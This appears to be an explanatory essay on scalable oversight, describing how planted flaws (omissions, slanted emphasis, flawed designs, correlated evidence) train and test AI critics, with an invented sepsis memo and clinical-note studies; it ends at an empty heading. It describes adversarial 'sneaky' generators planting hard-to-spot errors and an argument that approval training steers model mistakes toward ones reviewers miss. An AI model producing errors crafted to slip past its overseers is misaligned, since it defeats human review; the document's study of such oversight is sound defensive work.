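# Planting non-local flaws to train AI overseers: omissions, inferior designs, slanted summaries and faults spread over many steps

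## Planted flaws and why some cannot be found in one place

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, and the term also covers the methods researchers have proposed for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasize that human attention is limited, so models have to be trained with little of it, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focus on models that may be better at the task than the people supervising them. Both problems seem to arise in an example from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), in which a developer trains a language model to work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. Someone would have to read the records and know the law to grade the model's answer properly.

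This matters because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the kind of answer people prefer when they compare its answers. If those people overlook a certain sort of error, the training does not discourage it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that training for approval concentrates a model's mistakes among the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

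*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of remedy. In debate, two models argue in front of a weaker judge. In prover-verifier games, a strong model has to produce solutions that a weaker one can check. In critique, a model writes down what is wrong with a piece of work to help whoever grades it. Early results for critique were encouraging. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people identified about 50% more of a summary's flaws when they also read model-written critiques of it. It is less clear how much of this has reached practice. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to build critics into its labelling process, but two years later *Comprehension Audits* reported no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

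### The game between perturber and verifier

Training a critic requires faulty work with the faults marked, and marking them in long pieces of reasoning is slow and expensive. Planting the faults avoids this problem, and the method is old. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a scientific paper to test peer reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five, as *The Peer Review Process* recounts. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a larger experiment, in which researchers put nine major errors into articles that had already passed review. More than 400 reviewers read each article, and on average they found about three of the nine at best. The experimenters could count the missed errors only because they had a list of what they had planted, which nobody has for an ordinary manuscript.

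In the training game, one model, the *perturber*, receives a sound piece of work and plants a flaw in it. Another, the *verifier*, receives the result and must find the flaw without the perturber's notes and usually without the sound original. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this game to mathematics, starting from two copies of the same small language model. One copy, the "sneaky generator", receives a problem and the opening steps of a correct solution, picks one of five types of error, and rewrites the latest step so that it is wrong. The other copy, the critic, receives the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, and judges whether that step is correct. The critic also trains on unaltered steps, so it cannot succeed by calling every step wrong. If the critic catches the error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, it gets −1 and the generator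 gets +1.

A generator could win by making a harmless change, since the critic would be right to pass the step. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have a language model finish the problem repeatedly from both the original step and the altered one. They keep the pair only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. The generator therefore has to plant a flaw that is both real and hard to see, and as each player improves, the other faces a harder opponent.

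What the designers get out of this is a label. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, explain what goes wrong without one. Their critic, CriticGPT, reviews computer code, and they could simply have trained it on ordinary answers from ChatGPT. But many of those answers contain no serious problem. Where there is one, the people who rate the critiques may not notice that a critique has missed it, and when a critique makes some obscure claim they may not be able to tell whether it is true. So the team paid contractors to insert bugs by hand and to write down what each bug was. A rater who knows the bug can see at once which critique caught it. When the team left the altered code out of the training data, the resulting critics did much worse, and the authors suspect that this was because raters agree less with one another when they have no known bug to refer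 to. (An automated grader made that comparison, not people.)

The label records only that somebody made the text worse in one respect, so the original may have had flaws of its own. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), which plants flaws in proposals for machine learning experiments, states that the original need not be perfect and that the label holds as long as the altered version is less sound along the edited dimension. That works when a judge compares the two versions, but less well when a verifier reads one text alone, because a verifier that correctly objects to an unplanted fault in the "sound" version will be penalized. Such faults are not rare. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 clinical notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy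 in every note.

### A sound memo to damage

The *sepsis memo* serves here as an example of work known to be sound. The memo, its hospitals and all its figures are invented. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that staff need to notice early. The memo advises the management of two hospitals on whether to replace nurses' screening for sepsis with an automatic alert. The alert and the nurses screened the same patients, so both had a chance to catch every case.

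| | Sepsis cases | Caught by the alert | Caught by nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 | 300 (83%) | 252 (70%) |
| Hospital B | 40 | 20 (50%) | 28 (70%) |
| Together | 400 | 320 (80%) | 280 (70%) |

Using the alert at both hospitals catches 320 of the 400 cases, and using it at neither catches 280. Using it only at Hospital A and keeping the nurses at Hospital B catches 300 + 28 = 328, so the memo recommends the alert for Hospital A only. A reader who saw only the bottom row would favor the alert at both hospitals, but at Hospital B it would catch eight fewer cases than the nurses do now.

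### Local and non-local flaws

Suppose a perturber changes "83%" to "73%" in the sentence about the alert's performance at Hospital A. The sentence now gives 300 of 360 as 73%, so a reader can point to the error, and correcting the figure fixes the memo. This is a *local flaw*, and it passes two tests: one passage shows the error (the pointing test), and replacing that passage removes it (the repair test). A *non-local flaw* is one that no single passage shows. It can lie in any of four places.

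A flaw can be an omission. If a writer removes every figure that separates Hospital B from Hospital A, all the remaining sentences are true, but the reader has only the totals and will draw the wrong conclusion from them. Language models find omissions hard to detect even in an easy setting. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked what had changed. Three models scored above 86% at finding inserted lines in poems and code, but their scores fell by 57% on average when they had to name missing lines. Those models are now old, but Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in August 2026, which they attribute to an omission leaving no text to point at.

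The flaw can lie in a design choice that looks reasonable by itself but changes what the results prove. Suppose the memo had compared the alert's results in one month with the nurses' results in another. Neither month's results would be wrong, but the comparison would no longer isolate the alert's effect, because the patients would differ too. Ebadian and colleagues make the general point that nobody can call a design choice sound without knowing what job it does in the experiment.

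A third place to plant a flaw is in the memo's emphasis. The memo could include every number, all of them correct, but open with 80% against 70%, spend a page on the alert's success, and mention Hospital B only in a note near the end.

The last is a combination of steps. Suppose the memo cites three accurate reports in favour of the alert and treats them as independent confirmations, when all three draw on the same 360 cases at Hospital A. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this pattern on a much larger scale, in AI safety assessments that pool many research results. They argue that such an assessment could be badly wrong even if no individual piece of evidence is, because the pieces share assumptions and methods and the people pooling them misjudge how correlated the uncertainties are.

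The two tests do not always agree. The median edit in *Tampered ML* changes 2.0% of a proposal of about 1,050 words, or about twenty words. Restoring the original words makes the design as sound as it was, which satisfies the repair test. But the new words often describe an ordinary procedure, and only a reader who keeps the experiment's purpose in mind can see the harm. It seems right to let the pointing test decide here and call the flaw non-local, so the size of an edit is weak evidence of whether its flaw is local.

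The opposite disagreement arises when a text repeats itself. If the memo gives a wrong figure in the table and again in the summary, each passage shows the error, and correcting one leaves the other wrong. Such repetition is common in real documents. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they traced through their clinical notes appeared in more than one place. A repeated error is best treated as one local flaw in several copies. Omissions complicate the repair test in another way, because there is nothing to replace, yet inserting one sentence may be enough. An omission can also leave a passage one can point to, such as a heading that reads "Results at Hospital B" with nothing under it.

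The words "passage" and "shows" are also somewhat loose. If a passage could be as long as the memo, every flaw would be local, so a passage has to be short, such as a sentence, a table row or at most a paragraph. Whether a flaw is local also depends partly on the reader. A doctor who works at Hospital B might know from the recommendation alone that it is wrong, while an outsider would need the whole table.

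Most existing games plant local flaws, several by design. Chen and colleagues alter one step. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a "polluter" corrupts one window of a chain of reasoning. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), which works with image captions, reduces the perturber's reward when its edits spread too widely. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) leaves dispersed errors for later work. One reason is probably that local flaws are easier to verify. If one step in a mathematical solution is altered, a machine can rerun the problem to see whether the damage is real, but it can't check a memo with a missing paragraph in quite the same way.

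### Four measures

A judge might score two pairs of memos for quality from 0 to 10. Each pair consists of a flawed version and its *clean twin*, the same text without the planted flaw. In one pair the clean twin scores 9 and the flawed version 7, and in the other they score 6 and 4.

*Paired discrimination* is the fraction of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed version below its clean twin, with a tie counting as half. Here the judge gets both pairs right, so the value is 2/2 = 1.0. A judge that guessed would average 0.5. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of AI judge on clinical notes. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the planted flaw was an added or altered fact, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. The measure overstates how well a judge would do in ordinary use, where the judge has no clean twin and must decide about a single text.

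The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound texts that the judge flags as flawed. If the judge flags every memo that scores 6 or less, it catches one of the two flawed memos (the 4) but also flags one of the two clean ones (the 6). Its detection rate and false alarm rate are then both 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin for each memo. A detection rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate. For example, one design that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

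The cut-off may have been badly chosen. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem because it does not depend on any one threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* interprets it as the probability that a randomly drawn patient scores higher on the test than a randomly drawn healthy person. For the judge, it is the probability that a random flawed memo scores below a random clean one, whether or not they are twins. The example allows four such comparisons (7 against 9, 7 against 6, 4 against 9, 4 against 6) and the judge gets three right, so AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is again chance. Paired discrimination was perfect on the same four scores, but AUROC is lower because the flawed memo that scored 7, though below its own twin, scored above the clean memo from the other pair.

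*Cohen's kappa* measures something else, the agreement between two people or models that sort the same items. Two raters will agree on some items by luck, and kappa takes that luck out:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Say two experts sort 100 memos into flawed and sound, and agree on 80. If each calls half the memos flawed, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each calls 80 of them flawed, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of only 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains other definitions of chance, which give other values. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade how much clinical details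 mattered, with no written guidance, kappa was 0.177. With a written rubric it was 0.662, but a different pair of graders worked on different items, so the rubric may not account for the whole difference.

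## Specifying a flaw and writing its answer key

The work on CriticGPT set the pattern for planting a flaw together with a written record of it. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code and describe each one as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. The contractors also ran a critic model on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to spot.

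The description served as an *answer key*, the hidden record that lets a grader judge whether a critique has found the flaw. After planting a bug, the contractor ranked three model-written critiques alongside a "gold critique" made from their own description, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique included the bug. Raters agreed much more about whether a critique included the bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was an ordinary, poorly rated answer, and agreed more when it contained a planted bug with a description. The two sets contained different code, so the descriptions may not explain the whole increase in agreement. Critics trained without tampered code did worse on natural bugs as well as planted ones.

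The contractors typically scored their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, so it is probably better for someone other than the key's author to grade.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge limits of their method. The code was short, usually a few hundred tokens (word fragments), and never spanned several files. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than those raters had found in ordinary answers, and their distribution was quite different from that of the errors models make by themselves. The team also did not study bugs spread over many lines.

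### What the key should contain

A planted bug needs only a short description, because a programmer can look at the line or run the code and see that the program is wrong. A missing caveat is harder for a grader to recognize as a flaw, because every memo leaves out many things. An answer key that records only "the memo does not mention staffing" gives the grader no reason to think the omission matters.

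Ebadian and colleagues needed fuller keys for their flawed experiment designs. They had a model grade whether a judge's reasoning had found the planted flaw, and told it to break each key into five parts: the element that changed, its original state, its new state, how the change does harm, and the claim that no longer holds. A key for non-local flaws in general can build on this list.

It seems sensible to start with the claim or decision that the flaw affects, because a key that omits it is easy to dispute. When human reviewers did not judge one of Ebadian and colleagues' planted flaws valid, they usually agreed that the edit changed the experiment but did not agree that it made the experiment clearly worse. Some saw the edit as a legitimate alternative or a tradeoff. Less often, the item itself was badly made, for example with a key that did not fully explain how the two designs differed.

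The answer key then records what the perturber left out, chose, stressed or combined, in both the clean and the flawed version. Without the clean version, a grader may not be able to tell whether a change introduces the flaw or removes it. Ebadian and colleagues instructed their grader to refuse full credit to any critique whose proposed fix would put the flaw back in, which can happen when a verifier criticizes the right paragraph for the wrong reason.

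The key also needs to state what a reader will wrongly conclude and how the flaw leads them there. Ebadian and colleagues checked 8,781 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model picked the sound design when the designs were presented in one order but not the other. In 14.4% of them, the model named the right element without correctly explaining what was wrong with it, so a grader that checked only for the element would have passed them all.

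An explanation can be too specific as well as too vague. Cotroneo, De Rosa and Liguori (2025), in *PyResBugs*, described each of 5,007 real Python bugs at three levels of detail. For a bug that can freeze a queue, the most detailed description names the block and the variable that the faulty version lacks. The middle one mentions a change to the release mechanism and the deadlocks it may cause, and the most general gives only the type of fault. They wrote the descriptions to instruct models that insert bugs, not to grade critiques, but a grader probably needs something like the middle level. Requiring the exact edit could fail a verifier that understood the flaw, while "wrong algorithm" would match almost any complaint.

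Graders can differ widely over severity, so it helps to record the consequence behind the grade as well as the grade. The last entry is the smallest repair. Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, in *Field Studies on Resilience*, use a scheme that characterizes a software fault by the change needed to correct it, and the repair can also be used to test a planted flaw. If a careful reader still reaches the wrong conclusion after the repair, the perturber has damaged something else as well. For a non-local flaw, this entry should give the content of the repair, not its position, because a missing caveat could go in several places.

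### Planning the flaw before editing

The contractors for CriticGPT described each bug after they had inserted it. That order is riskier when something counts as a flaw only relative to a purpose, because someone who has deleted a paragraph can nearly always think of a reason why it mattered. Ebadian and colleagues plan the flaw first. They extract from a published paper a structured list of facts about one experiment, such as its conditions, data, metrics and controls, and mark anything the paper doesn't state as unspecified. A model plans a flaw from this list, then edits the prose to match the plan. They argue that separating the two steps helps keep the change methodological and not merely stylistic. It should also save work, since a reviewer can reject a bad plan before anyone edits the text.

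Models then check that the edit changes the experiment somebody would run, so that no single faithful implementation could satisfy both versions. For a memo, the equivalent test might be whether a careful reader of the flawed version would make a different decision or be confident without good reason.

The verifier must also be able to detect the flaw from the material it receives, without the source paper. A verifier rewarded in training for naming flaws it had no means of finding will learn to guess, and the easiest guess is that something is missing, which is true of any text. So the key should list the evidence that exposes the flaw and where the verifier can find it. When the flaw is an omission, deleting the caveat can also delete the evidence, so the evidence must appear somewhere else, such as in a source document or an appendix.

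### A complete key for the sepsis memo

The key below is for the flaw of combination described earlier, in which three reports cover the same cases at Hospital A. In this example, the reports come from the hospital's quality office, its sepsis committee and the company that sells the alert, and an appendix to the memo summarizes each one. The clean memo notes the overlap and therefore recommends that nurses at Hospital A keep screening alongside the alert for the first three months.

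| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision affected | Whether Hospital A stops nurse screening on the day the alert starts, or runs both for three months first. |
| What the perturber combines | Three accurate reports. The clean memo treats them as three analyses of one set of cases. The flawed memo treats them as separate confirmations, and so advises Hospital A to stop nurse screening at once. |
| Wrong conclusion | The reader believes that 1,080 cases support the alert's lead at Hospital A, when only 360 do. Anything unusual about those patients would affect all three reports, so their agreement adds little. |
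| Evidence for the verifier | In the appendix, each summary gives the same dates, the same wards, the same total of 360 cases and the same 300 caught by the alert. |
| Severity | High. If the alert does worse on later patients, no nurse will be screening for the cases it misses. The choice of hospital stays the same. |
| Smallest repair | State that the three reports share the same 360 cases, and restore the three months of overlap. |

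The flawed memo's advice to stop nurse screening at once looks reasonable unless the reader compares the three summaries. Suppose a verifier objects that one of the reports comes from the company selling the alert. This is a fair point about the right element, but it doesn't identify the planted flaw, so it would not count as an exact match under Ebadian and colleagues' rules. A verifier that wrote "these reports all describe the same patients, so they cannot confirm one another" would match the key, even though it quotes nothing from the memo.

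The evidence entry makes this key fair, because the verifier could only guess at an overlap if the appendix gave no dates or totals.

### Choosing the mix of flaws

Someone also has to decide how many flaws of each kind to plant. One option is to match how often each kind occurs in practice. Software engineers considered this early on for *fault injection*, which means putting bugs into a program on purpose to see how the system responds. According to *ProFIPy* (2020), which presents a fault injection tool of the same name, Christmansson and Chillarege proposed injecting bugs in the proportions found in operating systems in use.

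Two studies provide proportions to copy. Duraes and colleagues used the corrections to twelve open-source programs to classify 668 faults discovered after release. Code was missing in 64.2% of the faults, wrong in 33.1% and superfluous in 2.7%. The two most common types of bug in the collection of Cotroneo and colleagues were also omissions: a missing parameter in a function call (10.78%) and a missing "if" block (10.11%).

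These figures are a reason to doubt any training set made up mainly of wrong statements. But missing code is not necessarily a non-local flaw. Duraes and colleagues give the example of a forgotten condition in an "if" statement, which a programmer can fix in a single line. Only 12 of the 268 faults they class as algorithm errors consisted of small pieces scattered through the code. The proportions also may not carry over from software to prose, and Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often such flaws occur in real experiment designs.

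Copying naturally occurring flaws has a deeper problem, because a verifier is most useful for the flaws that other checks miss. Duraes and colleagues' field data became the basis of a technique for injecting realistic bugs. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) tested that technique in more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, and regression tests (the tests developers rerun after each change) consistently caught up to 72% of the injected bugs. So a bug can be of a realistic type and still be far too easy to catch. The share varies a lot, and *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010) had put it at only 15% for one database system.

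*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger as survivorship bias, in which people design testing tools around the faults those tools already catch. The researchers compared about 7,000 bugs that had escaped testing with the same number that had been caught. In C and C++, the escaped bugs needed longer and more complex fixes, but in Java the effort to fix bugs was more uniform.

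Oversampling a rare error can make sense if reviewers often miss it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 natural errors in hospital memos include 60 wrong figures, of which reviewers miss 10%, and 10 missing caveats, of which they miss 80%. Six wrong figures and eight missing caveats then reach decision-makers. Missing caveats are therefore the more common of the two among the errors that get through, and the case for oversampling them is stronger if they also do more harm.

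Oversampling some kinds of flaw can lead a model to overlook others, though. McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT's performance on planted and natural bugs and found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. A verifier trained almost entirely on severe omissions might similarly stop mentioning wrong figures, so every kind of flaw that matters should keep some minimum share of the training set.

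Keeping only the flaws that models miss also tends to keep wrong answer keys, because a model may "miss" a flaw that isn't there. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, then had people review a sample weighted towards the hard ones. Reviewers upheld 52 of 79 planted flaws (66%) where all three of the strongest models had failed, compared with 82 of 88 (93%) where at least two had succeeded. People therefore need to check more of the keys when a training set's flaws are harder. The rule that a critic must miss the bug at least once presumably carries some of the same risk, although a bug in code is easier to confirm.

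An uneven sample need not distort the final measurements if the builders know how uneven it is. The reviewers upheld 79% of the flaws they saw, but Ebadian and colleagues estimated a rate of 86% for the whole benchmark by weighting each level of difficulty by its share of the benchmark. The same correction would work for a verifier's detection rate if anyone knew how often each kind of flaw occurs naturally. Until then, it is safer to report the rate for each kind of flaw separately.

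Letting the perturber choose the mix of flaws can shift it in ways nobody intended. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, trained two models on the *PyResBugs* collection and asked them for one realistic fault per function in a set of functions from OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. They compared the results with faults from ProFIPy's fixed catalogue. On the 20 functions of one service that all three methods altered, the catalogue caused one crash of the service and seven silent failures, in which an operation seems to succeed but leaves something unusable. One model caused six crashes and two silent failures, and the other caused five crashes and four silent failures. The numbers are small, and no method caused such crashes in a second service. Still, a perturber that chooses its own flaws may drift towards obvious ones. The people building the training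 set could keep control of the mix by drawing the kind and severity of each flaw from fixed quotas, then asking the model to plan a flaw that fits.

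## Leaving out steps, caveats and edge cases

Missing code was the most common kind of bug in Duraes and colleagues' field data, and omissions seem to be at least as prominent in some AI writing. The best evidence concerns ambient scribes, products that draft a clinical note from a recording of a consultation. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of such notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors. The rate depends considerably on how much proof the auditors require. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion census of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, a panel confirmed only 618 of 5,898 suspected errors. It upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but 6.1% of the suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 suspected omissions that the panel rejected, about a quarter were turned down because the note stated the fact elsewhere, though a smaller pilot sample contained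 no such cases.

The same repetition makes omissions hard to plant. A perturber has to list the facts the source establishes, mark the ones that matter, and delete one of them everywhere the text states it. Someone then has to confirm that the fact is gone and that the text still reads naturally. Fox and colleagues followed this procedure to build 500 pairs of clinical notes, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with content added or altered for comparison.

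### Listing the facts and marking those that matter

It would be easiest to take the list of facts from a text that an expert has already written. Fox and colleagues could have used the notes in the two public collections, which clinicians had written, but their audit found too many important discrepancies with the transcripts, on average 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all the discrepancies were missing facts. If such a note served as the key, a scribe could lose marks for recording something that the clinician forgot. (The auditor was a single strict model and the notes in that collection are terse by design, so a different auditor might well have counted fewer.)

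The team therefore worked from the transcripts. A model reads the transcript without seeing any note and writes one fact per entry, with a supporting quotation of at most 25 words. Further model calls check for entries that the transcript doesn't support, trivial or missing facts, and anything that could only have come from outside the transcript. Each list gets one revision, and the team drops it if serious faults remain. Real recordings caused the most trouble. The team lost 19 of 57 lists with the first version of the instructions, partly because the model turned garbled speech into confidently stated facts. Better instructions, cleaner inputs and a rule for deleting disputed entries reduced the losses to 4.

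When the team tried the method on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed by hand. Its lists were also much longer, with 42.4 required facts per consultation against 24.1 in theirs. A second pass separated background from core facts, without which a competent clinician would call the note deficient. Two models then graded how much it would matter if the note got each fact wrong. A fact counts as critical if the next clinician might act differently without it, or if losing it would remove a safety net such as advice to return if a headache gets worse.

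These lists were also used to repair the clinicians' notes, and the repaired versions became the clean twins. Of the 98 repaired notes, 17 still failed the strictest check.

### Removing a fact from every place

The sepsis memo shows how much a perturber may have to delete. Suppose the verifier receives the memo with the two hospitals' screening records, and the perturber wants to remove the fact that at Hospital B the alert caught 20 of 40 cases while the nurses caught 28. If the perturber deletes only Hospital B's row from the table, a reader can recover the 20 of 40 by subtracting Hospital A's 300 of 360 from the combined 320 of 400. The perturber also has to delete Hospital A's row, the calculation that a mixed policy catches 328 cases, and the words that limit the recommendation to Hospital A. The edited memo then gives true but misleading totals, 320 cases caught by the alert against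 280 by the nurses, and recommends the alert without naming a hospital.

Fox and colleagues had one model find every statement of each candidate fact and a model from another family check the results. The second model corrected the entries for 23% of the facts, so a single pass would have missed many statements. Important details were especially likely to be repeated. Of the critical details that the lists had marked as easy for a scribe to get wrong, 51.6% appeared in more than one place.

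For most deletions, the team did not have a model rewrite the note, because a rewrite can change more than the target. Of the 277 planned pairs, 104 only needed a program to cut out the mapped text. Another 65 also needed small repairs to grammar or punctuation, and 77 needed a neighbouring clause removed because it no longer made sense. In the other 31, the attempted cleanup failed an automatic check, so the team kept the raw deletion.

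A panel of two models from different families then checked each result, with a third call where they disagreed. For a complete removal, the panel had to agree that the fact survived nowhere in the note, that every deleted passage had stated it, that no other fact was removed, and that the note did not look as if someone had cut it. The panel did not see the transcript, because an auditing model that saw it kept failing good removals on the grounds that the fact was still there.

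Only 71 of 126 complete removals (56%) passed. Of the 55 failures, 29 still contained the fact in some form and 28 read unnaturally; some failed both checks. Some of the targets were badly chosen. For example, "Past surgical and medical history" covers several facts at once, and it is unclear exactly which sentences state it. The team suggests using only single statements as targets for complete removal in future.

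They also made partial removals on purpose, deleting the main statement of a fact but leaving a trace of it. These passed more often, in 114 of 151 attempts. Some leave a *fragment trace*, such as a remark in the sepsis memo that results varied between the two sites. Others leave a *restatement trace*, a second full statement of the fact elsewhere. In the memo, this could be a footnote on the last page: "At Hospital B, the alert caught 20 of 40 cases and nurses caught 28."

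Keeping only complete removals would give a training set cleaner labels, but most of the facts left in it would be ones that a note happened to state once, and these are unrepresentative of what real notes contain. The partial label is imperfect. The perturber left exactly one mapped statement in each of the 151 partial removals, but the panel found more than one in 71 of them.

### Asking a judge whether anything is missing

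Fox and colleagues tested eight judges, which received the transcript and one note and gave an overall verdict or score. Even with the clean version of the same note for comparison, the judges did little better than chance on omissions, and without it they were almost useless. The best design that scored notes from 0 to 10 flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

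Changing how the judge was asked helped very little. The instructions for the judge that the team's company uses in production included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered paired discrimination slightly, from 0.518 to 0.505, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it only to 0.556. Asking the judge eight times and combining the answers added about 0.04 on average. An automatic search for better prompts found some that did better on the notes used to select them, but the gains disappeared on other notes.

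These results come from one family of models, which had no room to reason before answering, so they don't show that no model can answer the open question. A plain judge improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on a held-out subset of the pairs when given a large reasoning budget. A Gemini model given one of the same prompts flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the clean ones. In both experiments, added content was still much easier to detect than missing content, and the reasoning budget widened the difference.

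People may not have the same weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Checking listed facts one by one

Replacing the open question with many closed ones did help. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another call removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by severity. The judge then decides for each fact whether the note states it fully, partly or not at all, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean ones.

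On the held-out notes, the last rule, about critical facts, caught 20.6% of omissions, while a cut-off on the average across all facts caught 7.6% from the same verdicts and with the same false alarm rate. The average hardly changes when one fact out of about 38 is missing. Notes with omissions covered 92.9% of their facts, against 95.3% for clean notes.

The other successful method uses a single prompt from the automatic search. It tells the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, all in one call. The prompt had seemed no better than the others until the team gave the judge enough room to do this. The judge then scored nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, and flagging everything below 10 caught 36.9% of the omissions with 6.2% false alarms. This method costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

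The pipeline may still be the better template for training a verifier. Each of its flags identifies a missing fact, which a grader can check against the answer key, whereas the single prompt returns only a score. A verifier rewarded for giving flawed notes low scores could earn that reward without finding what is missing.

The list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. When the team gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786.

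One objection is that the pipeline does well because it works the same way as the procedure that planted the omissions. The team answers that a cruder fact-checking recipe with entirely separate prompts did equally well in the paired test. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without telling the physician which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. These answers are reasonable, but the physician is one of the paper's authors, and the team builds evaluation tools commercially.

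The method also depends on a good list, and models can be poor at writing one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models list every member of a set, such as every word on a list that contains a double letter, and also judge the words one at a time. The models were much better at judging. When they reviewed finished answer keys, they detected wrongly included items six to seven times more often than missing ones. Those models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning closed the gap where a simple rule defined the set. Nobody has such a rule for the important facts in a consultation, so auditing the fact lists was presumably worthwhile.

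A check for missing facts does not catch invented ones, because adding a false statement leaves every true one in place. The pipeline scored only 0.661 in paired discrimination on added or altered content, so it also needs an ordinary fact-checking judge. The single prompt scored 0.978.

### The omissions that both methods missed

Both methods fail when a full restatement remains in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), barely above its false alarm rate on clean notes.

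| What survives of the fact | Pairs tested | Best of the eight judges, paired discrimination | Single prompt, share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 0.690 | 53.3% |
| A fragment | 86 | 0.607 | 27.9% |
| A full restatement | 57 | 0.526 | 7.0% |

The sepsis memo shows why. A judge that asks whether the memo states Hospital B's results will find the footnote and answer yes. But the manager who reads only the first page will see 320 against 280 and an unqualified recommendation.

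Some of these deletions probably do no harm, and a verifier would be right to pass those notes. In 37 of 61 such pairs, the surviving statement is in the note's assessment and plan, where the next clinician is quite likely to look. But Fox and colleagues point out that in 55 of the 61 it is under a different heading from the deleted one, so a reader may have to go through the whole note to find it.

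The answer key used for training should therefore include both the fact and where it has to appear. In the memo, Hospital B's results belong beside the pooled totals or the recommendation, and putting them in a footnote does not repair the flaw. Fox and colleagues propose something similar, scoring each section of a note separately, but have not tested it. Moving a fact to a footnote is also close to slanting an account, where every fact is present but the emphasis misleads.

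### When leaving something out is legitimate

A verifier also has to learn which missing facts to ignore, and the false alarm rates show that this is hard. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag notes for missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. The cruder method, which checked about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

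Whether an omission is legitimate seems to depend on whether the reader would decide differently, or lose a safeguard, without the missing fact, and on whether this document was the place to give it. A manager who already has the full table doesn't need it again. Length is a poor guide. Suppose someone sends the manager one line: "Use the alert at Hospital A and keep nurse screening at Hospital B." It omits every figure in the memo, but following it leads to the right decision. The version with the pooled totals contains far more information and leads to the wrong one.

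Training sets should include harmless deletions so that verifiers can learn to tell them from harmful ones. For instance, removing the names of the wards from the sepsis memo would be a *sham edit*, a harmless change that the perturber makes in the same way as a planted flaw. Flagging it counts as a false alarm.

The distinction is even less clear in real notes. When the team ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, using the rules set on the planted pairs, the pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the census had confirmed no error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the census had a strict standard of proof. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions at a false alarm rate of 5.2%. More encouragingly, when the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it named the fact that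 the panel had found missing in 34 of 45 cases.

### Showing the original, or changing the source

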